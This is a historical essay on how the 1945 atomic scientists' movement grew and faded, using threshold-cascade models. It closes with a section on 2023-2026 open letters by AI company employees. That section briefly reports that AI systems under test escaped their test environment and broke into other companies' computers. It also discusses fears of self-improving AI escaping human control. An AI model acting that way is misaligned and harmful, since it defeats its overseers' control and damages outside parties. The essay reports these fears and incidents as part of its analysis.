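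Physicists who returned to research increasingly relied on military money. The Navy opened an Office of Naval Research in August 1946 and became a major supporter of university science, while the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories. A professor whose students depended on a Navy contract had a reason to avoid quarreling with the armed forces, even though the Navy did not require a promise of silence and many contracts paid for unclassified work. Research also left less time for such quarrels.

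Fear of Communism was a more direct threat. On 21 March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all federal employees. The order did not cover most of the movement's members, because they did not work directly for the government. But the McMahon Act already required an FBI investigation of anyone who wanted access to restricted data. Drueding reports that from 1947 scientists with a record in the movement or in left-wing causes found it increasingly hard to get clearances. In October 1947 the Emergency Committee was considering spending about $900 to send Edward Levi, Byron Miller and some of its trustees to discuss clearance procedures with the Atomic Energy Commission.

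The best-known victim was Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee and now directed the National Bureau of Standards. The House Committee on Un-American Activities, under J. Parnell Thomas, accused him of associating with spies. He was never found guilty of anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. Thomas was already attacking atomic scientists in 1947, but his committee did not publish its main charge against Condon until March 1948, when the scientists' campaign had largely faded. The charge therefore cannot have started the decline, though it helps to explain why the movement did not revive.

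The movement had begun to restrict itself much earlier. In the summer of 1946 the executive committee of the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed Daniel Melcher, who ran the organization. The committee denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding found FBI documents showing that it wanted to remove any possible Communist influence. People in the movement later circulated memoranda asking members to separate their political opinions from scientific facts in their statements. The Emergency Committee would have benefited from this advice when it presented its six "facts" in 1946, but in the late 1940s the advice also made scientists less willing to speak about policy at all.

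### Whether silence spread as speech had

If people speak because others are speaking, they can also fall silent because others do. Suppose the ten scientists with thresholds of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 are all speaking, and each will continue only while at least that many others do. All ten continue, because each has nine others speaking and none needs more than nine. Now suppose a new danger, such as losing a clearance, raises every threshold by one. The most cautious scientist needs ten others, has only nine, and stops. The next needs nine, now has only eight, and stops too. The number of speakers falls from 10 to 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and finally 0, although the danger alone would have silenced only one scientist.

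Something like this may have happened after 1947, when fewer scientists were making political statements and each one who did was easier to single out. The memoranda about separating facts from opinions would be consistent with this, since members could infer from them what their colleagues now considered safe. Melcher's dismissal might also have made people in other organizations more careful about whom they worked with.

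But there is little direct evidence that people stopped because others had stopped. In October 1945 Herbert Anderson had written to Los Alamos explaining what scientists at Chicago were thinking and why, but in the Emergency Committee's correspondence, Minett, Johnson and Hanszen wrote about money, time and isolation, and none of them mentioned colleagues who had fallen silent. The deadlock discouraged everyone at once, and each scientist who applied for a clearance faced the same investigation whatever the others did. These causes would have produced a decline even if the scientists had not been watching one another. Membership does little to settle the question, because a frightened scientist could stop giving speeches but keep paying dues.

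Some scientists were still becoming more willing to be linked to the cause. Berkeley had no scientists' association in 1945, when Lawrence was discouraging his staff from expressing opinions. By December 1947 a group there was exchanging letters about atomic energy with scientists abroad, and its letterhead listed Arthur Compton and Oppenheimer among its sponsors. Both men had kept their distance from the lobbying of 1945. Sponsoring an educational project was much safer than opposing the War Department, so the threshold for mild public activity may have kept falling while the threshold for political dissent rose.

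The Emergency Committee was largely inactive by 1950 and dissolved in September 1951, according to SNAC's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*. Its remaining money went to the *Bulletin*.

### Did the scientists have any influence?

In Langosco's (2022) summary in *Linkpost* of the report *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis argue that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough, and that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably has to be the person who makes them. Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill, who responded by agreeing to keep the bomb secret and have him watched. Szilard failed to persuade Oppenheimer or reach Truman. The scientists then spent two years seeking international control and did not get it.

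Langosco accepts a weaker version, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with, but is not fully convinced by the strong one. Szilard's own history counts against the strong version, because the letter he drafted for Einstein in 1939 helped launch the bomb project. Burja and Lerangis could answer that this was luck, since they claim only that outsiders cannot affect decisions reliably. The McMahon Act is harder to explain away, because scientists with no official power helped replace a bill that the War Department, the President and their own former directors had supported.

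Wittner argues that scientists and their allies helped to stigmatize the bomb by publicizing the horror of nuclear war, and made it harder for governments to use it again. No government has used one in war since 1945, but it is difficult to say how much the scientists contributed. In October 1945, before the Federation existed, nearly 70 percent of Americans already thought that nobody should use atomic weapons again. The news from Hiroshima had probably done more to form that opinion than any physicist's lecture, though the movement may have helped to sustain it.

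Zaidi and Dafoe give the best reply. They conclude that the failure of international control was "overdetermined", with several sufficient causes, including Soviet and American mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. If so, the failure is a poor test of whether the scientists had influence. The scientists did help turn international control from an idea in secret memoranda into official American policy in less than a year, with Oppenheimer writing much of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the scientists' new prominence, which got them a hearing in the press and in government. Burja and Lerangis are right that the scientists had little control over the plan after that, as Baruch's changes show, but even with full control of American policy they would have needed Stalin's agreement.

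## What lowered the scientists' thresholds for speaking out

In July 1945 seventy people at Chicago signed a petition about the bomb, but none of them had spoken about it publicly. By the end of October roughly 1,200 scientists had joined public groups or signed public statements. At least nine things changed for them that year, several in the same fortnight, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But a cause that was already present while everyone kept silent cannot have been enough by itself, and one that affected silent and outspoken people equally explains little about who spoke.

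### Germany's defeat and the difference between two laboratories

In the July petition, Szilard and his colleagues gave Germany's defeat as their reason for writing to Truman. They said that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". The defeat moved people at Chicago to write only to the government. Nobody on the project spoke publicly for three months after Germany surrendered on 8 May.

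At Los Alamos it had even less effect. Paul Olum and Aaron Novick, who had both worked there, gave a joint interview to a student newspaper, the Oregon Daily Emerald (1982). Olum thought they should have stopped when Germany surrendered. Novick recalled that scientists at Chicago had seen the bombing coming and petitioned against it, while he and his colleagues were so involved in preparing and testing the bomb "that we lost our good sense". Philip Morrison, in the *Phillip Morrison Interview* (1999), remembered working sixty-hour weeks and feeling like an enlisted soldier. He said that in the days before the first test it was very hard to think about the implications.

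In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen argues that the scientists who remained at Chicago had more time to debate the bomb's use because the main work on it had moved elsewhere by 1943. But Hansen also describes some of them as unusual. In the First World War, Franck had been an officer in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. His friend Bohr criticized him harshly for it, and Franck came to regret it deeply. Given that history, he might have objected to the bomb even if he had been busy.

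People who moved between the sites help separate the effect of the work from the effect of the people. Morrison came to Los Alamos from Chicago in August 1944. As a technical adviser at meetings on targets, he argued for warning the Japanese. Officers replied that a warning would endanger the aircraft, and he concluded that nobody was going to listen to such ideas.

Robert Wilson, who had called the wartime meeting about "the gadget", carried technical news between the laboratories about once a month. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he said that he also heard talk at Chicago of demonstrating the bomb and repeated it at Los Alamos, and that nobody had forbidden him to do so. Some people at Los Alamos had heard the Chicago arguments and still did not organize, so the deadline explains their inaction better than ignorance does.

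Later events also favor the deadline as the explanation. Scientists at Los Alamos formed an association on 30 August, six weeks after the test. The Chicago association is usually dated to 26 September, although this is disputed and the alternative is 7 August. If the Los Alamos scientists had simply cared less than their colleagues at Chicago, they should have been slower to organize. However, the deadline, the war and the official silence ended at almost the same time, so the end of any of the three could have allowed them to organize.

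Time to think accounts for Chicago's memoranda, ballots and petitions, but it does not by itself explain why scientists spoke out in public. In July, no scientist at either Chicago or Los Alamos was doing so.

### The changes of August

After Truman's announcement on 6 August, people could mention the bomb, but officials immediately tried to limit what they said. In a memo dated 8 August, Oppenheimer passed on a message from Robert Patterson of the War Department and reminded his staff to maintain secrecy (Oppenheimer 1945, *Memo from J. Robert Oppenheimer to all members*). The next day Colonel Nichols addressed the residents of Oak Ridge on the front page of their newspaper. Gest quotes him as telling them to reveal nothing beyond the official releases, because "this tremendous weapon must be kept our weapon alone".

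The legal change was narrow, even after the Smyth report. But without it, none of the other causes could have produced a public movement, because in July 1945 a scientist who went to a newspaper risked prison. The end of official silence should therefore rank first among the causes, even though most scientists stayed quiet for weeks afterwards.

The end of the war also made it easier for scientists to criticize the government. Alice Kimball Smith, the movement's main historian, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview* that even people who had lived through 1945 found it hard to remember how uncertain the war had seemed and how much they had feared what Japan might still do. Criticizing the government would have felt very different while soldiers were preparing to invade Japan than in September. The first association and Samuel Allison's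 protest against secrecy both came after the surrender.

Most of Szilard's colleagues probably needed peace as well as permission before they would speak out. The dates can't prove this, because Japan announced its surrender only nine days after Hiroshima, too soon for anyone to have organized much. Szilard, who rarely waited for others, wanted to tell people what they were facing as soon as the bombs had fallen.

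Horror at what the bombs had done is one of the weaker explanations for why the scientists spoke out, though it is the most obvious. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Fred Vaslow's Interview* (2013), Vaslow, a junior chemist at Los Alamos, recalled that he and his colleagues cheered when the loudspeakers announced that the first bomb had fallen on Japan. "A few days later", he said, people began to think about the consequences and formed their association. The interval is doubtful, because the association came more than three weeks after Hiroshima, and Vaslow also placed Hiroshima about a week after the first test, when it was three weeks. The order of events is more believable, since few people would invent a memory of having cheered.

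After Nagasaki, Szilard asked the University of Chicago's chaplain to include a prayer for the dead in any service and to take a collection for the survivors. Olum thought the second bombing upset most of his colleagues because the first had already made the point. Novick said he really felt the consequences and became ill only much later.

Firsthand reports from Hiroshima came too late to start the movement. Morrison returned from inspecting the city in late September or early October, after the Los Alamos association had written its statement. He had already seen many burned-out Japanese cities, and Hiroshima looked much like the rest. He was struck that one plane had done as much damage as a thousand. This was a point about future wars, as was most of what the scientists said in public that autumn, and people at Chicago had been thinking about such wars since 1944. Horror probably had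 more influence at Los Alamos than at Chicago, because fewer people there had let themselves imagine what the bomb would do.

The scientists also became famous in August. Morrison recalled that during the war, most of the other people at Los Alamos had never heard of the great physicists among them. A few months later, according to von Hippel, members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet even the young ones. On 29 October, according to Newswise (1999), LIFE magazine gave two full pages to an article by 28-year-old John Simpson, David Hill and Eugene Rabinowitch.

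Fame gave scientists a reason to expect an audience. In Granovetter's terms, this raised the benefit of speaking out and left the risk much the same. Yet the most famous men on the project mostly stayed out of the movement. Oppenheimer had been advising the government since May and felt he could not take an active part, although Kimball Smith says he quietly advised the young men who ran the Washington office. Scientists who could speak directly to officials had less need to publish in magazines, so prestige mattered mainly to people who had none of their own before August and no access to officials.

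Scientists who were about to leave their jobs could also speak out more easily, because the Army had less power over them. Leaving during the war was unpleasant. When Joseph Rotblat quit Los Alamos in 1944, the government tried to portray him as a Soviet informant, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Those who stayed depended on the Army to protect them from the draft. When Vaslow received a notice that he was eligible for service, the colonel in charge had to write to his draft board. The board let him go that December, and he went back to Chicago to study.

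Leaving the project may have made it easier for the scientists to speak out. By early 1946, Time reported, they had walked out on it "almost to a man". Allison, who had threatened in September to study butterflies, was running a new research institute. Ernest Lawrence, whom the magazine described as "doggedly keeping his mouth shut", was an exception, probably because his Berkeley laboratory was still too closely connected with the Army. His staff had formed no association. But people at Los Alamos were organizing while they still worked there, so the prospect of leaving may have been enough to lower their thresholds.

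### Ignored advice and the self-interest explanation

Distrust of leaders grew at different times in different places, so its effect is easier to test than that of anything that changed for everyone in August. Scientists at Chicago learned in June and July that the government would not answer them. At Los Alamos, most people still trusted Oppenheimer in late September, even though the War Department had blocked their statement. Their first serious doubts about him came with the May-Johnson bill in October.

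During the war, being ignored had left Morrison with "very minimal expectations" of what he could do. But once scientists could address the public, a failed appeal to the government became a reason to try the newspapers. Herbert Anderson's letter of 11 October, in which he said his confidence in the project's leaders was shaken, is unusually good evidence because he wrote it while his mind was changing. Most evidence for the other causes comes from recollections decades later.

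Some scientists already distrusted the Army before Hiroshima. Wilson recalled that about twenty people came to his meeting in early 1945, and that many suspected the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. That suspicion was then a reason to finish the bomb. After Hiroshima, the only way left to act on it was to protest publicly.

The threat to scientific freedom raises the possibility that the scientists were mainly protecting their own work. Drueding describes the May-Johnson bill as a call to arms that suddenly gave the new associations a political cause. Even scientists who had left the bomb project were unsure what research they could do. Joseph Kennedy, a chemist in St. Louis, told Time that the Army had forbidden him to do anything "connected with the bomb". The Army had not said what that covered. Some physicists took up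 cosmic rays, hoping the subject was allowed. Allison complained that the Army wanted to pay scientists "to produce things, and keep quiet".

There is a good case for this explanation. Allison's threat in September was about censorship, and the movement grew fastest while Congress was considering ten-year sentences for careless talk. Opposition to secrecy also appealed to scientists outside the project's laboratories. The 515 at Harvard and MIT wanted to warn the public about an arms race as well, but The Harvard Crimson's headline, *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945), emphasized their concern about secrecy.

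The order of events is evidence against the idea that the scientists spoke out mainly to protect their own research. The Franck report, the July petition and the Los Alamos statement all came before anyone outside the government had read the May-Johnson bill, and all three were mainly about the danger of the bomb. International control would also have put new restrictions on nuclear work, yet the scientists kept campaigning for it after Congress settled the terms of their research in August 1946.

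Self-interest did not always favor speaking out. Lawrence wanted money from Groves, which gave him a selfish reason to keep quiet, while a young physicist who wanted to publish had one to protest. The threat to research probably explains much of the timing and size of the October campaign. It must have brought in people who had been content with the bombing of Japan, but it does not explain why so many scientists were already worried in July.

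Only one of the nine causes, the sight of colleagues organizing, could produce a cascade. The founders at Los Alamos wanted a forum where their views could be "publicly and authoritatively expressed", according to SNAC's *Association of Los Alamos Scientists*. Such a forum was a great help to a 25-year-old chemist, because several hundred other names would appear beside his own. But an association can also keep its members quiet, as the one at Los Alamos did in September.

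The table ranks the nine causes by how much each probably contributed to scientists speaking publicly, as opposed to protesting privately. It is fairly certain that the top four causes belong above the other five, but the order of those five is close to guesswork.

| Cause | When it changed | Whom it affected most | Probable effect on public speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of official silence | 6 to 12 August | Everyone | Essential |
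| End of the war | 15 August | Everyone | Probably essential for most people |
| Threat to scientific freedom | October | Project scientists and university physicists | Large, mainly on the October growth |
| Distrust after ignored advice | June and July at Chicago, September and October at Los Alamos | People who had tried official channels | Large |
| Colleagues organizing | September, and much more in October | Junior staff, and scientists outside the project | Moderate, and growing |
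| Jobs to return to | Autumn | People leaving the project, but not Lawrence's staff | Moderate |
| New prestige | August | Young scientists without access to officials | Moderate |
| Germany's defeat | May | Chicago, and part of Oak Ridge | Small, though large on private protest |
| Horror at Hiroshima | August | Individuals, perhaps more at Los Alamos | Small on the timing, larger on the urgency |

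### Whether it was a cascade

A cascade requires people who waited for others to act, and there is little evidence of them. The Los Alamos scientists did wait in September, but for Truman's message to Congress. Wilson and Allison spoke out without waiting for anyone. In the letters that historians usually quote, no one offers to sign if others will.

Whether one site's action prompted the next to act depends on the month. In August and September the groups had the same news and the same grievances, so they hardly needed one another's example. But they had already been exchanging ideas. Kimball Smith said that the idea of international control was "very much in the air" at Los Alamos and had come partly from Chicago. Couriers such as Wilson had been helping to spread it for months. This private persuasion makes the groups' nearly simultaneous start less surprising but does not make it a cascade.

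In October one site clearly influenced another. Anderson wrote from Chicago to Los Alamos, people from several laboratories met in Washington, and within weeks scientists elsewhere were forming groups on the same pattern. But the bill reached Chicago and Los Alamos within about two days of each other, so much of what looks like imitation could be two laboratories reacting separately to the same text.

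The third test is whether the opinions scientists voiced in October already existed in July. At Chicago, many did. Simpson and Hill, who wrote the LIFE article with Rabinowitch, had signed the July petition, and Rabinowitch had drafted the Franck report. According to the Nuclear Museum's timeline, Simpson went from signing the petition to leading the new organization and advising in the Senate within a few months.

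Simpson was not typical, though. The Chicago association began with about 200 members and the petition had 70 signers, so at least 130 members had not signed. Some of them may never have seen a copy, and the cases of Franck and Rabinowitch show that a worried person could decline to sign. Others may have been afraid to sign in July or may not have been worried until August. Only the change from fear to speech involves a threshold. The Chicago poll suggests that few of the 130 were content to leave the bomb entirely to the military, but it included no question about an arms race.

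At Los Alamos, beliefs seem to have changed more. The cheering of Vaslow's colleagues and Novick's loss of good sense both suggest that people had not yet thought the matter through. Olum remembered that "a lot of us" had wondered about setting off a bomb over Mount Fuji or somewhere similar, but he also said that most people accepted the bombing as inevitable. By 2 November the concern was common knowledge. In a speech reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), Oppenheimer told the association that he had nothing to say that would strike most of them "with a great flash of enlightenment". It is not known how many of them already shared the concern in July.

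The start of the movement in August and September was almost certainly a response to a common shock. At Chicago the shock mainly led people to voice opinions they already held, while at Los Alamos it probably changed what they believed, or at least what they paid attention to. The growth in October was partly a response to a second common shock, the bill. A cascade more likely than not added to that growth, but persuasion could explain much of the same growth. The best candidates for a true cascade are the groups that formed later and farther away, among scientists who had mostly not been under the project's orders and had working examples to copy, though they too had their own research to protect.

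The movement in 1945 most resembles the earlier example of ten imaginary scientists in which half speak at once and the other half follow. It looks much less like the example in which a single scientist sets off the rest. The actual proportions in 1945 are unknown.

### What people remembered, and which records could settle it

Kimball Smith wrote her history of the movement as an insider. She moved to Los Alamos in 1943 and taught school there, and her husband, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, helped assemble the core of the first test bomb. After the war she became an assistant editor of the *Bulletin*. When she was finishing the history, Oppenheimer let her read his papers on Bohr, which he had shown to only one other person, the historian Herbert Feis. Her closeness to the scientists gave her access to rare evidence, but it may also have made her less critical of the movement's account of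 its own motives. Later writers rely on her heavily, so their agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

Although she was careful, she misremembered the date of Oppenheimer's farewell speech, from which she had taken the title of her book. In 1982 she placed it in mid-October 1945, but he gave it on 2 November. The two-week error matters because only four weeks passed between the release of the bill and the national meeting in Washington, so it could make a cause look like a consequence.

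Wilson told his interviewer that he had come to favor a demonstration independently of Chicago, but almost at once added that the idea may well have come from there. Interviews are poor evidence about influence because people often do not know where they got an opinion.

The date of the interviews is also a problem. Wilson spoke on 23 April 1982, Kimball Smith three days later, and the Oregon newspaper printed Olum and Novick's conversation on 21 May, all during a popular campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race. Olum called that race a disaster, and Novick said that the weapons themselves had become the enemy. Men who felt this way in 1982 could easily have remembered their doubts as earlier and stronger than they were. Their least flattering memories, such as Novick's pleasure in the headlines after Hiroshima, are therefore some of the most useful. Nobody made a comparable effort to interview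 the scientists who never joined anything.

Better evidence probably exists in the archives. The American Institute of Physics' *Association of Los Alamos Scientists records, 1945-1948* include membership lists and minutes. The Association of Los Alamos Scientists' *The Los Alamos News Letter, October 25, 1945* (1945) described the group's committees and membership close to the time people were joining. If the lists are dated, a historian could see whether people joined all at once in early September or in rounds, and whether members of the same research group joined together. The historian could also compare similar lists from Chicago with the names on the July petition to find out how many of the 130 or more who had not signed were among the first to join.

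The Army's lists of the petition's signers record when many of them left the project. Comparing those dates with the Chicago membership records would show whether they joined before they left the Army's payroll or only afterwards. If most joined afterwards, employment should rank higher among the explanations. The letters that passed between the laboratories from August to October matter most, because one of them might contain evidence that hasn't been found so far, a statement from a scientist who was ready to speak and wanted to know who else would.

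## Public warnings by people who build AI, 2023 to 2026

In 2026, employees of AI companies published statements close to saying that they were ready to speak out and wanted to know who else was. Historians have not found a statement of that kind from 1945. The most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies, mainly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind). Some of the people who build these systems fear that a later one could become far more capable than any human, escape human control and kill everyone.

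### The first statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Few of its signers worked at the leading AI companies. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After that, junior researchers at these companies could cite their bosses' signatures when they wanted to talk about extinction, although criticizing the company itself was still risky.

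In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter, usually called "A Right to Warn", saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. CASMI, a research center at Northwestern University, found it baffling that the letter focused on legal agreements instead of the dangers of AI. But if the agreements kept people quiet, it made sense to deal with them first.

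### "Where the others stand"

The first large letter of 2026 was about military use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the same uses. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse as well. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They wanted the letter to create "shared understanding and solidarity" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

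This is close to Chwe's argument about common knowledge, and the signatures grew roughly as a cascade would. An early count by The Decoder gave nearly 50 signers at OpenAI and 175 at Google. By 28 February there were 93 at OpenAI and 573 at Google, according to the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and by 10 March the total was nearly 900 (Fortune, 2026). About three quarters of the signers therefore appeared on the list after the first count, when they could see that colleagues had already signed.

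Some of that growth had other causes. The organizers confirmed that each signer was a current employee, so the published count probably lagged behind the actual number of signers. The dispute also escalated while people were signing, and each new development could have led employees to sign even if they paid no attention to the list. Some signers withheld their names from the public, so they may have felt protected more by anonymity than by the number of other signers. In March, employees of both companies went further and backed Anthropic's legal fight with the government in a court filing.

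### How more than 1,100 names appeared in one afternoon

By the summer, AI companies were also talking about slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, really wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into other companies' computers.

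A week later, on 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. If AI systems designed better AI systems, which then designed still better ones (recursive self-improvement), their abilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers thought that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

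A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, saved on the first day has 1,134 signers. The count on the letter's own site later reached 1,171. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a count of 1,224 the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. So about 86 percent of the people on the August list had signed before the letter's release or within hours of it.

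Mowshowitz also reproduces a tally that Andrew Trask made on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is the least reliable. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so Trask must have used the staff of Google DeepMind or something like it. But the signers included people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business, so the true share at Google DeepMind was probably lower. Trask also found the signers by searching the web page for company names, which could count some people twice if they had left comments. Still, these errors are too small to explain the gap between Anthropic and the other two companies. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its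 chief executive signed the letter, so its employees had more reason to sign and less to fear from signing.

According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, word of a circulating petition reached it on Tuesday morning, and the petition was published that afternoon with over 1,100 names. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, credits Bloomberg with the first report. To an outsider, more than a thousand people seemed to speak at once, as they would after a common shock. The security incident a week earlier was an obvious candidate, and one signer, Walker Smith of Meta, called it a warning sign.

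But the organizers had been collecting names in private, and a cascade could have happened there. An engineer might have signed because they heard the chief scientist had, then told a friend, who did the same. Or each person might have agreed with the text and signed without asking who else had. The signing dates would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published list puts the best-known people first and gives no dates.

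Collecting names in private also made a public cascade less necessary. When organizers publish a petition only once the list is long, someone willing to be one of a thousand critics but not one of ten can sign early. A public cascade could account for at most the roughly 190 people who signed between launch and 2 August, and some of them had probably just not heard of the letter before. These later signers included Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist who now runs his own company. News reports in September still gave the total as more than 1,300, so the growth had largely stopped.

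Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous. Dozens of those worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive and several cofounders had signed under their own names. These employees presumably had less to fear from the company than from other sources, such as online abuse or a future employer. One of them wrote that politicians and other outsiders seemed to think AI's abilities might be marketing, and did not realize that insiders were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four".

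Several signers described the letter as a way to create common knowledge. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown and thought it valuable to show broad agreement. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the laboratories could all see that the others also wanted to slow down.

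Common knowledge could be enough to fulfill Klingner's hope if each company would slow down provided the others did. Axios, however, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing ahead even if the others slow down. In that case, companies would still be tempted to cheat even if they knew that everyone preferred a slower race. They would also need a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating, which is one reason to ask for governance tools as well as more signatures.

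### Mild wording and its critics

The signers made the same request but disagreed about how dangerous AI development was and how to respond. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good if people improvised it in a crisis, and he signed because he wanted them to plan it properly. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted the option of an indefinite ban, while Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

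Mowshowitz identifies three choices that made this breadth possible. The drafters asked for preparation rather than immediate action. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown". They also did not spell out the danger of extinction, so people could sign without endorsing any particular view of it. In July 1945, Szilard had also widened support for his petition by softening it. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who does not favor stopping AI development, called this the first such letter to seem "meaningfully reasonable".

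Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), thought the drafters had given up too much. He criticized the text clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reprints. The letter begins with the observation that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes while they disagree over whether its chance of collapse is 2 to 20 percent or 90 percent.

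He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He thought readers would take it to mean problems that companies already had, such as models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant that future AI might wipe out humanity. He thought security measures and oversight would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence, and that mentioning them made the problem sound manageable. He wanted the drafters to write that society might need the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. He argued that the word "may" already protected anyone who was unsure.

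Soares still called the letter progress and praised its plain warning about automated research. Mowshowitz also disliked the opening sentence and preferred Soares's version of the central clause. But he argued that using the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and correct. He defended the mention of security measures, saying they are necessary even if not sufficient. Soares thought the reference to monitoring work "already underway" was meant to suggest, falsely, that the companies had things under control, whereas Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which could present the request as an extension of existing policy.

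Mowshowitz is probably right that stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures. Hadfield and McCoy, for example, could hardly have signed a call to stop. But Soares is right that the milder wording leaves readers less informed. An official who sees 1,324 names learns that many insiders want an available brake, but not how many of them expect to need it, or why. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

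The companies had reasons to prefer mild wording, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's language. According to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who signed were therefore hardly dissenting from their companies.

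The companies' approval led some critics to suspect that the letter was meant to advertise AI's power or to obtain regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the letter, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. His testimony is some evidence about the people he knows, but the companies could still have supported the letter out of self-interest.

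### A resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 or 8 September (reports differ) he announced his resignation in a long social media post. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them well but were trying to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to build it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

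Coxon also described people hiding their opinions, much as in Kuran's theory. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers toned down their views with reporters, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two colleagues who publicly supported him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

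Earlier resignations had attracted less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had been saying much the same thing for years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought the difference was that current staff had confirmed some of the researcher's claims. The writer Cal Newport found the staff's replies more shocking than the resignation itself. It is harder to dismiss a head of alignment science who agrees and stays in the job than an employee who leaves in protest and may be a disappointed outlier.

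Giving up money also made Coxon more credible. He left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he could no longer gain from raising the company's valuation. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, spoke only hypothetically about giving up his equity, writing that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

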